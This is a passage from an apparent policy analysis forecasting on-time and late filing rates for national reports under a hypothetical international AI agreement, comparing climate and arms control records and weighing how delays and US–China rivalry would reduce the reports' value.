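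| First report, on time | 26–60% | 43% | +5 | −10 | 38% (16–65%) | 23 (10–39) |
| First report, after 18 months | 68–88% | 78% | +5 | −5 | 78% (63–93%) | 47 (38–56) |
| Later yearly report, on time | 19–41% | 30% | +5 | −5 | 30% (14–46%) | 18 (8–28) |
| Later yearly report, after 18 months | 50–60% | 55% | +5 | −5 | 55% (45–65%) | 33 (27–39) |
| Policy update, on time | 2–22% | 12% | +5 | −5 | 12% (0–27%) | 7 (0–16) |
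| Policy update, after 18 months | 59–79% | 69% | +5 | −15 | 59% (44–84%) | 35 (26–50) |

Each range rests on two or three cases and is not a statistical confidence interval. Another analyst could defend adjustments twice as large. The ranking of the documents is more reliable than any single figure. First reports should arrive on time more often than later ones, and new policies should arrive on time least often.

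Joint filing could also distort the count. If the EU submitted one policy for all its members, as it does with climate pledges, 27 of the 60 parties would be on time or late together.

Eighteen months is a long time under this agreement. By then, any party that hasn't sent its next yearly report is six months late, and its next policy update is due in another six months. A government could file continually and still be behind.

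Many of the reports that do arrive will be incomplete. Only five of 20 US agencies (25%) had complete information in their early AI inventories. About two thirds of the 2020 climate pledges had enough detail for analysts to compare them with earlier ones, but that is an easier test than completeness. If these shares hold for the 47 first reports expected within 18 months, between 12 and 31 would be complete and checkable. So between 20% and 52% of the parties would have filed a complete, checkable report, even though nearly four fifths would have filed something.

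### Is AI too much like a weapon for this comparison?

The strongest objection to the forecast is that it treats AI, a security technology, like carbon emissions or prison conditions. A government might lose a military advantage by describing its best AI systems, but not by reporting its methane emissions. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, warn that many proposals for AI institutions rely on light analogies and may copy bodies that don't suit the problem. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* adds that the United States and China may be less willing to regulate themselves on AI than on climate.

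The same objection can support a more hopeful forecast. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that states accepted IAEA inspections, which they might otherwise have thought too expensive or intrusive, because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Governments that feared AI as much might report on time to reassure one another.

The forecast already includes security agreements, and their record is no better than the climate one. If it were based on Resolution 1540 alone, the forecast for first reports would fall from 38% to 21% on time and from 78% to 68% after 18 months. For later reports, the 18-month forecast uses only arms control records, while the on-time forecast also uses the BTRs. Only the policy forecast depends mainly on climate pledges, because the security agreements covered here do not require states to renew a national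 policy at fixed intervals.

The hopeful version depends on governments sharing the fear, and it is not clear that they do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) contrasts the lack of international consensus on AI risks with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima. The recent declarations suggest that concern is spreading, but neither the United States nor China signed the September call or the Paris declaration. Nuclear reporting is also checked by inspectors, whereas the Manchester Compact so far offers independent checks on companies. If states accepted inspections and real penalties for not reporting, this forecast would probably be too low.

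There is a good case for comparing AI agreements with both arms control and environmental agreements. Finke notes that AI combines the catastrophic risks of nuclear and biological weapons with a problem found in environmental policy, that restrictions may cost countries short-term economic gains. A comparison limited to arms control would miss the commercial reasons for delay, which matter a lot when the technology is also a major industry.

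### One missing report or forty

A filing rate weights every party equally, but a few states host nearly all the companies that build the most advanced models. According to Camelli and de Mooij, American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while over 150 countries have none.

Suppose the United States hosts 60% of advanced AI development in the invented agreement, China hosts 30%, and the other 58 parties share the remaining 10% equally. A missing Chinese report would leave out 30% of development, while forty missing reports from the smaller parties would leave out about 7%. If 45 of the smaller parties filed and the two large ones did not, the committee could announce a filing rate of 75% but have information on only about 8% of development.

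The large parties' records in other international processes are not encouraging. The United States has left the Paris Agreement and twice missed its Universal Periodic Review. China filed its latest climate pledge about nine months late. The two also seem to be moving in different directions on AI. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) reports that China and 28 other countries founded the organization in July 2026. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes an American approach that relies on executive power and company proposals, without a treaty. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain's plan needs the support of both the United States and China.

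Suppose two rival governments each had an even chance of filing a report. If they decided independently, the chance that neither would file would be a quarter. But neither is likely to describe its best systems while the other stays silent, and if each filed only when the other did, that chance would rise to half. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning would apply to any agreement in which two rivals hold most of the information.

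Companies could fill part of the gap. The US government did not sign the Paris declaration, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did, and they committed to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks. Readers might therefore learn more about American AI from company documents than from a late national report. These disclosures would still be incomplete, because Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

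### What a nine-month delay would cost

The median climate pledge in the 2025 round was about nine months late, which is 15% of a five-year cycle. A country's emissions don't usually change much in that time. The same delay would be 75% of a yearly AI reporting cycle.

In July 2026 Finke put American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a report that arrived nine months late could describe a gap that the rival had already closed. The fastest construction of a major AI data centre took about four months, according to the same paper, so a facility could be built and brought into full operation between a report's deadline and its arrival.

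The information would be older still if the report covered a calendar year. If the report on 2028 were due on 30 June 2029 and arrived nine months late, at the end of March 2030, it would describe systems released 15 to 27 months earlier. Even if it arrived on time, those systems would be 6 to 18 months old.

Development may be getting faster too. Andy Burnham said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors of the AI Security Institute, who had written to him the day before, found that companies already use AI to develop new models, according to Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026). OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

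A report can also go out of date even when the model it describes hasn't changed. According to the notes to the draft superintelligence treaty, new ways of prompting an old model could make it perform much better on an important test. The draft addresses this by keeping its technical thresholds under review.

A national report's description of the country's AI law or regulator could stay accurate for years, so a nine-month delay there would be about as tolerable as it is for climate pledges. The sections on capabilities and incidents would lose most of their value in that time.

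Rules for companies already work on a much shorter schedule. Under the EU's code of practice, companies that sign must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on its severity, send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and file a final report within 60 days after that (Future of Life Institute, 2025). California allows 15 days for several types of incident. If governments shared these reports with one another as they arrived, the yearly report could summarise incidents that other states already knew about, and a late yearly report would do less harm. If they held the reports until the yearly deadline, a state that filed nine months late could leave the others unaware of a dangerous incident for more than two years.
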